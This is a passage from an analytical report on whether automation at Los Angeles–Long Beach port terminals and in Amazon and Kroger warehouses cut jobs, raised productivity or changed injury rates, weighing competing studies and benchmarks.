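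The port's staff also calculated the loss per worker, because dockworkers get their shifts from a shared hiring hall. If 160 jobs were lost, the two ports' 9,000 full-time-equivalent workers would each lose less than an hour a week, or 1.8% of their pay. If TraPac filled its spare capacity with cargo from neighbouring terminals, the loss could reach about 560 jobs, though growth at the other terminals might offset some or all of it.

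Both sides later published studies of what happened. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2024), by Justie and colleagues, followed two years later.

| Study | Data | Measure | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nacht and Henry (for the employers) | Employers' records of paid hours, port container counts | Total paid hours, without mechanics and guards | 2015 and 2021 | Up 31.5% at the two automated terminals, 13.9% at the others |
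| Flaming and Burns (for the union) | Dockwork hours and container traffic | Hours per container; hours ashore relative to hours aboard ship | Losses in 2020 and 2021 | 572 to 627 jobs a year lost, or 4.4 to 4.8% of about 13,000 |
| UCLA Labor Center (for the state) | Interviews, earlier studies, six meetings of a ten-member panel | No job count of its own | None | No clear proof that automation is more productive, safer or cheaper |

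Nacht and Henry count all the hours worked at the two automated terminals, while Flaming and Burns ask how many hours each container takes. Cargo at the two terminals grew faster than hours, so labour per container fell. According to figures from the UCLA Labor Center, container traffic at the two ports grew by more than 30% between 2015 and 2021, and the automated terminals' share of it rose from 9% in 2013 to about 18%. If their share was still 9% in 2015, their traffic grew about 2.6-fold while their hours rose 31.5%, so each container took roughly half as much dock labour as before. At the other terminals, traffic rose about 17% and hours 13.9%, so labour per container barely changed.

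The employers' own claims are consistent with this. The Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* describes modern terminals as about 50% more efficient because they move more cargo per work hour. At that rate, the same cargo would need a third fewer work hours.

Flaming and Burns's comparison of work ashore with work aboard ship is a useful check because it allows for growth in cargo. Automation has barely touched tasks on the ship, so hours there rise and fall with the amount of cargo. If each hour aboard needs fewer hours ashore than before, automation is a likely reason. They calculated their percentage less carefully, dividing full-time-equivalent jobs by a headcount that includes part-time workers, so it isn't strictly a share of the work.

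Nacht and Henry's starting year is also questionable. They treat 2015 as the last year before automated operations, but TraPac introduced its first driverless equipment in 2014. If TraPac had already cut its hours by 2015, measuring from that year overstates the growth since then.

The remaining disagreement is about where the extra cargo would have gone without automation. Nacht and Henry assume that the ports would have lost it to rivals, while Flaming and Burns conclude that most of it came from conventional terminals in the same two ports.

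Either study could be right, depending on the year. Nacht and Henry cite a forecast, made before the pandemic surge, that the ports would reach full capacity in 2028. Until then the conventional terminals should have had room for most of the cargo the automated ones took, which favours the union's study. The surge of 2021 favours the employers' study, because traffic rose 17% in a year, ships queued offshore, and extra capacity probably did let more cargo through. Flaming and Burns therefore calculated losses for the years in which their assumption about diverted cargo is weakest. Nacht and Henry ended their comparison in a year of record traffic, when paid hours were probably unusually high.

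Atkinson and Bowman (2024), in *Strike at U.S. Ports Brought Debate Over Automation Front and Center*, observe that the research has split "along the lines of vested interests". Those interests show mainly in which measure each side chooses. A dockworker who wants to know whether fewer shifts are available needs the total hours across both ports, which rose. Someone deciding whether to allow another automated terminal needs the hours per container, and must also judge whether the cargo would have come anyway.

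The UCLA Labor Center made no new count, so it did not settle the matter. It relied on Flaming and Burns and on a simulation by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation. The simulation assumed that 50, 70 or 90% of the jobs judged at risk would be automated and that productivity would rise by 10%. It projected that after ten years the county would have between 3,480 and 6,450 fewer jobs than it would without automation. These figures are forecasts that depend heavily on how many jobs the modellers chose to automate, not evidence of jobs lost.

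Brian Justie, who co-wrote the report, called predictions of total job loss "largely overblown" in a UCLA Labor Center statement and said that today's technology "simply isn't more efficient, productive, or cost-effective than human workers". The second claim goes further than the report, which found only that the evidence did not clearly show an advantage.

The effect on jobs has been easier to see at the Patrick terminal in Sydney's Port Botany, where the workforce fell from 436 to 213 within two years after automated straddle carriers arrived, according to the UCLA report.

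### Safety: the argument and the records

Safety was the managers' most important reason for automating and the benefit they rated highest. Nineteen of the 32 gave it the maximum score, and only one saw no improvement. The argument is that a driverless yard keeps most people away from heavy machines that could hit them. Lashing still requires people, and Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis name it among the main sources of accidents.

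Whether safety appears to improve also depends on the denominator. In an invented example, dockworkers at a terminal spend 600,000 hours a year in the yard, with 12 injuries, and 400,000 hours on the ships, with 16. The rate is 5.6 injuries per 200,000 hours. Automation then halves both the hours and the injuries in the yard. The terminal now has 22 injuries instead of 28 for the same cargo, a fall of 21%. But those 22 injuries occur in 700,000 hours, so the rate rises to 6.3, because the more dangerous work on the ships is now a larger share of the total. A safety claim based on injuries per container and a criticism based on injuries per hour could both be correct.

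Automation could also add risks. Interviewees told the UCLA researchers that a battery fault set fire to a driverless vehicle at a Long Beach terminal, and that crane operators found it hard to concentrate when the machine did most of the job. At the Port of Auckland, three dockworkers died in the four years after automation began in 2016. The UCLA researchers blame managers who set unrealistic output targets to make up for lost productivity. If so, the automation project contributed to the deaths, though the driverless machines may not have caused them.

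There is very little public injury data to test whether automation makes terminals safer. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis cite a 2014 paper by Grau, which found that full automation could cut the injury rate by 40%. They describe an earlier attempt to quantify the effect on the US West Coast as somewhat ambiguous. GAO's evidence that automation can reduce injuries comes from interviews. The Pacific Maritime Association writes in its 2025 report that modern equipment has made work safer, but gives no injury rate to support this.

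The Pacific Maritime Association collects injury data from employers that compete for its annual safety awards, who must report their injuries and hours. The prize goes to the terminal with the lowest rate of lost-time injuries, those that keep a worker off the job, but the association lists only the winners and not their rates. The winners include automated terminals. TraPac came first among mid-sized container operators in the *PMA Annual Report 2017*, and Long Beach Container Terminal has led the largest group in another year. The two leaders of the largest group in the 2017 report, West Coast Terminal & Stevedore and Everport, are not on Nacht and Henry's list of operators using or planning automation.

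Pier 400's safety award is weak evidence that automation made the terminal safer. APM Terminals lists the award among its achievements for 2025, but Port Technology's *APMT Scoops Multiple Safety Awards* reports that the terminal also won it for 2015, when people still drove its yard equipment. That was its seventh win in nine years.

Fishermen's News reported that Pier 400 had 6.01 lost-time injuries per million hours worked in 2011, 22% fewer than the year before. Driverless machines played no part in that drop, so a similar drop after automation would be weak evidence that automation caused it. Chance would also make even a large effect hard to detect at one terminal. If automation cut the 2011 rate by 40%, as Grau thought possible, a terminal would need about 39 injuries before automation and 23 after it for the 95% range to exclude no change, by the method used for the two warehouses.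 That would take about 6.5 million hours of work in each period. A terminal with a million hours a year would need six and a half years of records before automation and as many after, or longer if automation reduced the hours worked. Combining the records of all the automated terminals on the coast would reduce the number of years needed, and the employers' association already collects the necessary figures.

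## Warehouse robots: promised output and measured output

Warehouse workers receive goods, store them, pick them to fill orders and ship them. Those who work on foot spend much of the day walking between shelves. Robots can remove most of that walking but help less with other steps, so a vendor can truthfully advertise a large gain at one step while the warehouse as a whole improves much less.

### How the robots save labour

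Amazon made one warehouse robot design famous after it bought the design's maker, Kiva, in 2012. A flat robot drives under a tall fabric shelf unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker at a fixed station, who takes out the item while the next shelf approaches. Other workers fill the shelves in the same way, so the robots cut walking from both storing and picking. In an invented example, a worker spends 25 seconds walking to each item and 15 seconds finding and scanning it, which allows 90 picks an hour. If a shelf is always waiting, each pick takes only 15 seconds and the worker can make 240 an hour.

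Other robots travel with the picker through ordinary aisles. A robot carrying the boxes for several orders stops at the right shelf, a screen shows the worker what to take, and the robot drives to the packing area by itself once the orders are complete. The worker no longer pushes a cart or walks back to packing, but still walks between shelves. If the robot cut the walk in the example from 25 seconds to 10, the worker would make 144 picks an hour.

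Dense grid storage has no aisles. Bins sit in tall stacks under a metal grid, and robots drive across the top, lift out the bin they need and deliver it to a worker at a station. They first have to move any bins on top of it. AutoStore, a Norwegian company, and Ocado, a British online grocer that equips other retailers' warehouses, both sell these grids. A grid saves floor space and walking, and Ocado (2026) now also offers robotic picking on the grid. The American company Symbotic stores whole cases densely and has robots stack them on pallets, which saves more labour on deliveries to shops than on single-item online orders.

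The formula from the port example, for speeding up one part of a job, applies here too. If picking takes half of a warehouse's paid hours, going from 90 to 240 picks an hour raises output at the picking station by 167%. But it cuts the building's total hours by only 31%, so orders per paid hour rise by 45%. Robots also need technicians, and Amazon expects its newest sites to need 30% more maintenance and engineering staff. If such staff had worked 5% of the hours before, the gain would fall from 45% to 42%.

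### What the vendors counted

In October 2023 Amazon launched a system called Sequoia at a warehouse in Houston. It replaces fabric shelves, which make workers reach up and stoop, with boxes called totes. Mobile robots carry the totes to a tall frame, which slides them into a workstation between mid-thigh and mid-chest height. A robotic arm then combines half-empty totes so that full ones go back into storage. Amazon said that Sequoia identified and stored incoming goods up to 75% faster and cut the time an order takes to go through the building by up to 25%.

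Amazon's figures for storage speed and order time don't measure labour. Faster storage lets Amazon offer goods for sale sooner. The time an order spends in the building includes waiting between steps, so an order can leave sooner even if workers spend as many minutes on it as before. Both figures are also best cases, since Amazon states them as "up to" a given amount. Amazon published them when it had only just launched the system at one site, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure*.

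Small changes of wording also alter the size of the claim. Amazon claimed a cut in time of up to 25%, which would raise speed by up to 33%, but GeekWire reported a smaller gain, that orders go out up to 25% faster. Amazon's "75% faster" claim for storing could mean that it takes 43% less time, if the figure refers to speed, or 75% less time, which would quadruple the speed.

A year later Amazon opened a much larger Sequoia site in Shreveport, Louisiana, and repeated the figure of up to 25% for processing time. It also said it was "aiming" for a 25% improvement in its cost to serve customers during peak seasons. Fortune (2024) described both figures as expectations. The cost figure is closest to what a robot buyer would want to know, but it was a target for a site that had not yet hired all its staff.

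Stretch, a robot arm made by Boston Dynamics, unloads up to 800 cases an hour from trucks, according to ITIF's *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch* (2023). That is the top speed of one machine at one step of warehouse work. Ocado's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (December 2025) credits the company's newest products with "significant increases in productivity and network capacity" at the American grocer Kroger, but gives no figure for the increases.

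| Vendor and date | Claim | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2023 | Up to 75% faster | Identifying and storing incoming goods |
| Amazon, 2023 and 2024 | Up to 25% less time | An order's time in the building |
| Amazon, 2024 | 25% better | Cost to serve customers at peak (a target) |
| Boston Dynamics, by 2023 | Up to 800 cases an hour | One machine unloading trucks |
| Ocado, 2025 | "Significant increases" | Productivity and capacity, without a figure |

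Amazon cites no outside measurement for its output figures. To check them, a researcher would need Amazon's records of orders, hours and costs at each site from before and after the robots arrived.

There is some independent evidence on picking speed. Brad Greenwood of George Mason University, with Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran, analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers at robotic sites reported pick-rate targets that were in some cases two to three times as high as at traditional sites, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*. That is consistent with the time pickers save by no longer walking. But a target is not an achieved rate, people who post about their jobs may not be typical, and the two kinds of site may stock different goods. Pick rates also don't measure the output of other workers in the building.

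### Falling productivity in the official figures

National statistics cover all warehouse workers, and they show output per hour falling while robots were spreading. *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), gives an index of output per hour worked in warehousing and storage, set at 100 for 2017. The index doubled from 61 in 1992 to 123 in 2014, then fell every year to 90 in 2019. Amazon alone had more than 750,000 robots by late 2023.

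Output per hour kept falling after 2019. BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) reports an average fall of 4.1% a year between 2019 and 2025, or 22% in total. Over those six years, output grew by about 16% and hours by about 48%. With the two series joined, output per hour in 2025 was roughly 43% below its 2014 peak, despite rising 1.4% that year.

ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours automation, sees the same decline as a sign that warehouses have too few robots. It cites estimates that the average American warehouse was 43 years old in 2022 and that only 6% were under ten years old, and argues that old layouts are hard to convert. That may be right, but its productivity figures are inconsistent. It reports that since 2015 output rose 39%, hours rose 170% and productivity fell 35%, but those changes in output and hours imply a 49% fall in productivity (1.39 / 2.70 = 0.51).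 The 35% is close to the bureau's figure for 2015 to 2021, so at least one of the other two must be wrong or cover a different period.

The index can't show whether robots deliver the promised gains, because it mixes warehouses that have robots with the many that have none, and because the work itself changed. In Logistics Management, a warehouse-software vendor points out that picking 25 items for 25 consumers takes more labour than picking one case of 25 for a shop. The vendor has an interest in making warehouse technology look effective, but a simple calculation shows the same effect. Suppose a worker can pick 2,500 items an hour by the case, or 100 an hour singly. Picking 100,000 items, 10% of them singly, takes 136 worker-hours. If robots double the single-item rate to 200 while online shopping raises the single-item share to 50%, the same volume takes 270 worker-hours, so items per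 hour fall by about half. Without the robots, the new mix would have taken 520.

Shoppers used to do some of the extra work. Mandel (2020), an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, found that the unpaid time Americans spent per head shopping for goods other than groceries and petrol fell 27% between 2007 and 2018. Warehouse and delivery workers took over part of that effort, and their hours count in productivity statistics while a shopper's do not. An experiment in BLS's *Expanded Retail Sector* is consistent with this shift. Retail productivity grew 2.6% a year from 2007 to 2019, but the growth fell to 2.0% a year when BLS counted every hour worked in transport and warehousing as retail work, an extreme assumption. Online shopping may therefore have made selling goods more productive and storing them less so, but neither change isolates the effect of robots.

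Output is also hard to define for a warehouse that sells nothing. BLS usually calculates an industry's output by dividing its revenue by a price index. But many warehouses belong to the retailers they serve, and since the 1990s the official classification has mostly placed them under warehousing instead of retail, as the National Academies' *Measuring Retail Employment and Labor Productivity* (2021) explains. Oxford Economics' *Checking the count* (2026) argues that official statistics still treat warehouses as places for storage. Goods often pass through several buildings without changing owner, so the work done on them has no market price to record.

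The resulting figures can change substantially when BLS revises them. In the 2025 edition of BLS's *Sectoral Output for Transportation and Warehousing*, the dollar value of the industry's output grew 0.8% in 2023. After adding data from the latest economic census, BLS raised that figure to 14.3%. The older productivity index fell 5% that year, while the revised index for general warehousing, which covers most of the industry's workers, rose 9%. A promised gain of 25% at some warehouses would be hard to detect in a national series when revisions can change a single year's figure that much.

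### Why robot buyers differ from other firms

Comparing individual firms avoids the mixing, but firms don't buy robots at random. Robots are expensive, and installing them can interrupt work for months, so buyers tend to be companies with money to spend, newer buildings and enough orders to keep the machines busy. Such companies might well have pulled ahead of their rivals even without robots.

Suppose a firm ships 100 orders per paid hour when it buys robots and 130 two years later, while similar firms without robots go from 80 to 88. The buyer now leads by 48%, a figure a vendor might advertise, but it already led by 25% before the purchase. Comparing the two rises, as with the warehouses North and South, leaves a gain of 18% (1.30 divided by 1.10). Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes any gap that existed before the purchase and would have stayed the same size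 without the robots.

Comparing a buyer's productivity gains with those of other firms doesn't remove a gap that was already widening. If the buyer's productivity had been growing 8% a year before the purchase, against 5% at the other firms, it would have risen from 100 to about 117 in two years without robots, and the robots account for only an 11% gain. Researchers check for this by comparing the two groups over several years before anyone buys. They can also study a staggered rollout, comparing sites that already have robots with sites still waiting for them. This helps because the company chose both groups of sites to get robots eventually. The comparison still misleads if the company sends robots first to the sites where it expects orders to surge.

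Greenwood and colleagues compare robotic and traditional sites within Amazon, so differences between companies can't explain their results, but Amazon chose which sites would have robots. Applying these methods to output would require data that companies rarely release. The injury summaries that large American warehouses file with the government include hours worked but not orders shipped, so outsiders can calculate a site's injury rate but not its productivity.

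### Kroger's centres

A buyer's decision to close a site can reveal its judgment of a system even when the operating data stay private. Kroger and Ocado began their partnership in 2018 and originally planned 20 automated centres within three years, according to Sharecast News (2025). By 2025 there were eight. Supply Chain Dive reports that the companies paused new sites in 2023, then announced two more for 2026. On November 18, 2025, less than a year after that announcement, Kroger said it would close three centres in Florida, Wisconsin and Maryland that had opened between 2021 and 2023. Its interim chief executive, Ron Sargent, said they had not met the company's operational and financial expectations (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

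Kroger expected charges of about $2.6 billion. In its release, it attributed them to both the closures and an automated network "not meeting financial expectations", so the sum covers more than the three failed sites. Kroger (2025) also forecast that the changes to its online business would add about $400 million to that business's operating profit in 2026.

Kroger agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, mainly in place of the fees it would have owed for the three centres' capacity, and it also cancelled a planned site in Charlotte, North Carolina. Ocado expected the three closures to cut its fee income by about $50 million in its 2026 financial year, so the payment was equivalent to up to seven years of those fees. A company would be unlikely to pay that much to leave centres it expected to become profitable soon.

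Kroger judged the centres on profit, which depends on how many customers order, how far the vans drive and how much of the equipment stands idle, so its results don't show that the robots picked slowly. Sargent said that centres in dense areas with strong demand did better than those in less dense areas where customers were slower to sign up, according to Supply Chain Dive. Fixed costs can produce that pattern even if every robot works as promised. For example, if an automated centre has fixed costs of $40 million a year and spends another $6 on each order, it costs $22 an order at 2.5 million orders a year, $14 at 5 million and $11 at 8 million. If picking the same order in a shop costs $14, the centre is cheaper only above 5 million orders a year, though a vendor could quote the same excellent pick rate at all three volumes.

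Ocado's later deals reflect the same concern. In July 2026 it announced a new centre for an unnamed European retailer. It expects the retailer to move its existing online orders there quickly and the site to open at just over half its capacity.

Kroger's online business has since become profitable. Digital Commerce 360 reports that the three months to August 15, 2026 were its second profitable quarter in a row, with digital sales up 20%. Closing the three centres probably helped, but Kroger also moved more orders to its shops and gave delivery companies such as Instacart a larger role. Accounting may also explain part of the improvement, because writing down equipment removes its depreciation from later years. If $2 billion of the charge had covered assets with 15 years left, annual costs would fall by about $130 million without any change in how Kroger fills orders.

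Kroger kept five centres open, in or near Atlanta, Cincinnati, Dallas, Denver and Detroit. Ocado says that their efficiency and financial performance have improved significantly, but it has not published a pick rate or a cost per order. When Kroger closed its weakest sites, average performance across the network would have risen even if none of the remaining five had improved.

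## Warehouse robots: injury claims and injury records

Outsiders can check claims that automation makes warehouse work safer more easily than claims that it makes the work faster, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, publishes the injury summaries that large warehouses file. Amazon's robots carry shelves to workers who would otherwise walk to them, and the company says the robots also make the work safer. Journalists, a union-backed research group, academics and a Senate committee have all examined Amazon's injury records. Their conclusions differ mainly because they counted different injuries or compared different warehouses.

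### Amazon's figures for 2022

In October 2023 Amazon announced that in 2022 its robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable injuries and an 18% lower rate of lost-time injuries than its other sites. Recordable injuries are those that need more than first aid. Amazon cited only "company data" and gave no injury counts, hours worked or list of the sites in each group. On a separate page about robot safety, it repeats the claim without the percentages.

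When Amazon launched Sequoia, it claimed that injuries were lower at its robotic sites, but the 2022 figures came from the robots that preceded Sequoia. An Amazon executive told GeekWire that the company was not yet releasing data on Sequoia's effect on injuries. Retail Brew reported that injuries "dropped" by 15% and 18% at robotic sites, but Amazon had compared robotic sites with other sites in the same year, not measured a change over time. The gap could have existed before any robots arrived.

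The two groups may also do different work. According to *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), some Amazon fulfilment centres store small items and may use robots, others store large items, and sorting centres and delivery stations handle packages on their way to customers. If the non-robotic group included centres full of heavy goods, workers at robotic sites would strain their backs less often even if the robots did nothing for safety.

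On-site clinics could also affect the comparison, because an injury that needs only first aid isn't recordable. Committee staff toured a robotic fulfilment centre that had a clinic and a delivery station that had neither robots nor a clinic. If that pattern is common, robotic sites might record fewer injuries partly because they treat more of them on site. Comparing the same buildings before and after robots arrived would remove most of these differences.

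### Reveal and the Strategic Organizing Center

Three years before Amazon's announcement, Reveal, the publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, reached the opposite conclusion after analysing internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. According to Engadget, Reveal found that serious injuries, meaning those that required days off or restricted duties, were 50% more frequent at robotic warehouses than at others between 2016 and 2019. Reveal's article, archived by the AI Incident Database, gives a 2019 rate of 7.7 serious injuries per 100 employees, 33% higher than in 2016 and nearly double the industry's rate. The robotic sites had the higher rate in each of the four years.

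The Strategic Organizing Center also found higher injury rates at robotic sites. It works with three unions, and in its *Failure to Deliver* (2025) it urges Amazon workers to organise. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), the center's 2021 and 2022 reports used 2017 to 2020 injury data that Amazon files with the government.

The two analyses support each other less than they appear to, because both use injuries that Amazon recorded at many of the same buildings in mostly the same years. Any difference between sites with and without robots that is unrelated to the robots would therefore affect both. But because the counts come from Amazon, neither Reveal nor the unions could have inflated them.

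Amazon disputed Reveal's use of the term "serious injury" and said that the recovery time it grants had inflated the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). A company that sends injured workers home sooner will record more lost-time cases for the same injuries. That could explain some of the gap between Amazon and other companies, but it would explain the gap between Amazon's own robotic and traditional sites only if Amazon grants more recovery time at the robotic ones.

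### Higher picking quotas as the cause

Reveal's explanation was that Amazon raised its quotas when the robots removed the walking. Pickers who had handled about 100 items an hour had to handle up to 400, according to Carrier Management (2020). If each pick at a robotic station put half as much strain on the body as a pick in an ordinary aisle, working four times as fast would still double the strain per hour. Injuries per hour worked could then rise even as injuries per parcel fell.

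There is good evidence that the pace of work at Amazon's robotic sites is high. Workers at these sites told the Senate committee that managers expected them to pick up to 450 items an hour or store up to 350. Some packers had to seal 600 envelopes an hour. One worker supplied a photograph of a whiteboard listing the packing targets, and committee staff saw a similar board on a tour. These accounts match the higher targets that workers at robotic sites described online. Amazon says that it bases its expectations on what each site's team already achieves, and that most workers meet them.

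It is harder to show that the pace causes the injuries. In February 2021 the Strategic Organizing Center collected nearly 1,000 responses from Amazon workers in an online survey, and they blamed robots for a faster pace and a greater risk of injury. But people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and workers can't easily tell which of several changes hurt them. Carrier Management reports that OSHA wrote to Amazon about hazards as early as 2015. The recommended remedies included extra rest breaks and moving workers between tasks, which make sense if repetition is the problem. A stronger test would compare injuries at different paces in the same building.

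### Fewer severe injuries, more non-severe ones

The most careful published comparison is Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran's *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), in the labour journal *ILR Review*. They expected robots to reduce injuries by taking over some of the most dangerous tasks, but also to increase them by making the remaining tasks faster and less varied. To separate the two effects, they studied severe and non-severe injuries at robotic and traditional Amazon sites. *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, Such Science's summary of their 2023 working paper, describes data from more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020.

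Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, caused employees to miss work, according to George Mason University. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, often led to lighter duties without time off.

The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp during busy periods such as the winter holidays and Amazon's annual Prime Day sale. Because a building's layout, goods and robots barely change from week to week, a permanent difference between robotic and traditional sites, such as lighter goods, can't easily explain a gap that widens when orders surge. Extra hours and new seasonal workers might explain part of the widening, if robotic sites use more of either. Burtch and colleagues conclude that the faster pace accounts for at least some of the rise.

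Both effects also appeared in the online posts they analysed. Workers at robotic sites described the job as less physically tiring, but monotonous enough to make some burn out or "zone out".

Amazon decided where to put robots, so the 40% and 77% figures are associations and may partly reflect other differences between the sites. The study covers only Amazon and ends in 2020, before Sequoia and much of the robot fleet existed. It uses Amazon's own injury records, and Amazon's managers help decide whether an injured worker goes home or moves to another task.

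### When one class falls and the total rises

A company could use these results to argue that robots make warehouses safer, and a union could use them to argue the opposite. Suppose a traditional site has three lost-time and three light-duty injuries per 100 workers, and that robots change those rates by the two percentages.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Traditional site | Robotic site | Change |
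|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 3.0 | 1.8 | −40% |
| Light-duty | 3.0 | 5.3 | +77% |
| Both | 6.0 | 7.1 | +18% |

The total falls if lost-time cases make up more than about two thirds of the traditional site's injuries, and rises if they make up less.

This removes most of the apparent conflict with Reveal. Its "serious" injuries included the light-duty cases that Burtch and colleagues mostly classed as non-severe, so they could find fewer severe injuries at robotic sites while Reveal found more serious ones. The sizes of the effects still don't match. For the two percentages to produce Reveal's 50% increase, lost-time cases would have to be only 23% of serious injuries at traditional sites. The share across Amazon's warehouse and delivery sites in 2020 was 44%, according to the Strategic Organizing Center, which would give an increase of about 25%. The share at traditional sites was probably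 higher, because robotic sites lower the average, and the increase would then be smaller still. Reveal compared plain averages, so its 50% may include effects of location, goods or workload.

Amazon's claim for 2022 is harder to reconcile with either analysis, because its 15% covers all recordable injuries. The robotic sites may have improved after 2020, or Amazon may have compared them with a different group. The Strategic Organizing Center reports that Amazon reclassified 393 facilities from warehousing to courier services in its 2021 filings, although the work in them had not noticeably changed.

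Calling these injuries "non-severe" also understates some of them. Amazon's filings for 2024 include 1.69 million days of restricted or transferred work, an average of about 46 days per case even when lost-time cases are counted along with light-duty ones.

Whether a case counts as lost-time or light-duty depends on more than the injury. A worker who stays home with a strained shoulder is a lost-time case, but becomes a light-duty case if a manager finds a task that can be done with one arm. From 2020 to 2024, Amazon's lost-time rate fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers, while its light-duty rate rose from 3.3 to 4.5. The total injury rate fell only from 6.6 to 6.0. Some of the fall in lost-time cases may therefore reflect a change in what happens to workers after they get hurt.

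Amazon's safety reports emphasize the lost-time rate, which the company calls the measure of its most serious injuries. By that measure, its warehouses did better than others in 2024, with 1.0 case per 100 workers compared with about 1.4. The Nation (2024) reports that Amazon's light-duty rate was 5.1, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. An Amazon representative told the magazine that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors file their injuries under different industry codes.

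### A benchmark that contains the company

Amazon's rate in 2023 was about 6.5 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers. Amazon compared this with the official average of 5.4 for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, rather than the 4.8 for warehouses of all sizes. But Amazon employs most of the people in those large warehouses (79% in 2024, according to the Strategic Organizing Center), so their average largely reflects Amazon's own injury rate.

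Suppose, for the arithmetic, that the other large warehouses had a rate of 4.0. The average for the group would be 0.79 × 6.5 + 0.21 × 4.0, or about 6.0. Amazon's rate is 62% higher than that of the other warehouses, but only 9% higher than the average. If r is the company's rate divided by everyone else's, and s is the company's share of the workers, the ratio that appears in the comparison is

r / (s × r + 1 − s)

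This ratio stays below 1/s however large r becomes. A company with a 79% share therefore can't appear more than 27% worse than the benchmark, even if its warehouses are ten times as dangerous as the others.

The committee and the Strategic Organizing Center removed Amazon from the industry figures, using the injury reports that each warehouse files with OSHA. The choice of benchmark changes the 2023 result considerably:

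| Compared with | Benchmark rate | Amazon's rate of 6.54 is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses with over 1,000 employees | 5.4 | 21% |
| All warehouses | 4.8 | 36% |
| All warehouses except Amazon's | 3.7 | 77% |

The committee gives 31% for the second comparison, although its two rates imply 36%. The third figure is consistent with the second. If Amazon employed 39% of warehouse workers, as it did in 2024, an average of 4.8 implies a rate of about 3.7 at the other warehouses, which matches the centre's direct calculation.

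Amazon defends its choice of benchmark by saying that the buildings in the comparison average 1,400 employees. The committee counters that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses had more than 1,000 employees in 2023. Both can be true, because a few very large buildings raise the average. Amazon is right that size matters, because a company-wide injury rate is weighted by hours, so it depends mostly on large buildings, where the work may differ from that of a small depot. But matching on size doesn't justify including Amazon's own warehouses in the benchmark.

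The committee's preferred comparison group excludes Amazon but includes many warehouses smaller than Amazon's. A better test would compare Amazon's large warehouses with the 87 that other companies run, but the injury rate for those 87 can't be calculated from the official average of 5.4. If Amazon's large warehouses had a rate of 6.5, the others would need a rate of little more than 1 to produce that average, which is hard to believe. Either Amazon's biggest warehouses are safer than its smaller ones, or the official survey and the OSHA filings measure somewhat different things.

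An industry average that includes the company can also understate a good record. Amazon reports a 2023 rate of 6.3 for its courier and express delivery services, against an industry average of 9.7. If that average includes Amazon's own sites, the gap between Amazon and the other couriers was larger than these figures suggest.

If Amazon's robotic warehouses had an injury rate 15% below that of its other warehouses, as the company claims, their rate in 2022 was still at least 40% higher than that of other companies' warehouses. The committee calculates that Amazon's warehouses overall had 6.97 recordable injuries per 100 workers that year. A 15% difference would put the rate at robotic sites between 5.9 and 7.0, whatever the mix of sites. The Strategic Organizing Center found that Amazon's overall rate was 70% above that of other companies' warehouses, which puts theirs at about 4.1.

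### The Senate report and Amazon's reply

The committee published its report in December 2024, after an 18-month investigation under its chairman, Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of Amazon. Staff interviewed 135 workers, and nearly 500 told the committee about their experience. Amazon provided 285 documents, almost half of them training material for first-aid staff. The injury rates in the report come from public filings, so anyone can recalculate them. The evidence about daily work comes mostly from people who chose to contact the committee, and Amazon objects that 135 people can't represent a workforce of more than 800,000.

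The committee also criticises Amazon for measuring its progress from 2019, which was an unusually bad year. Amazon's overall US rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. At its warehouses alone, the rate was 9.0 in 2019, 24% higher than in 2017. By 2023 the warehouse rate was 6.5, about 10% below the 2017 rate and almost the same as the 2020 rate of 6.6.

The committee's strongest evidence on pace comes from Amazon's internal studies. During the pandemic the company gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed their speed targets. A team called Project Soteria studied both policies and found that each lowered the risk of injury. The team asked to make them permanent, but senior leaders refused, citing the effect on productivity and on-time delivery. Two years later the team again found a link between speed and injuries and proposed a slower pace, which Amazon rejected.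 Another team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times a picker could repeat the same movements in a shift before the risk of back injury rose, but Amazon did not adopt the limit.

Amazon's analysts had access to records that no outsider has, and they had no obvious incentive to find a problem that would be expensive to fix. But much else changed in 2020, including the number of new staff and the distance between workers. The analysts' findings also concern the pace of work in general, so they are evidence against robots only where robots allow managers to set a faster pace.

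Amazon replied that its own economists had reviewed Soteria and found it flawed, and that the Elderwand trial had shown that its intervention didn't work. It also pointed to a case in Washington state, where the labour department had cited it for exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, a judge cancelled the citations and ruled that the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says that an appeal upheld the decision. The ruling seriously weakens the argument about pace, but it doesn't prove that the pace is safe. The committee says it requested Amazon's internal studies of speed and injuries and received very little, so outsiders still can't judge whether the economists were right to reject Soteria.

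Amazon argues more broadly that speed can't be causing injuries, because its injury rates have fallen while its deliveries have become faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers. A parcel can arrive a day sooner on a shorter route without anyone picking faster, so the trend doesn't show whether a higher picking rate hurts workers.

### Injury rates in 2024 and 2025

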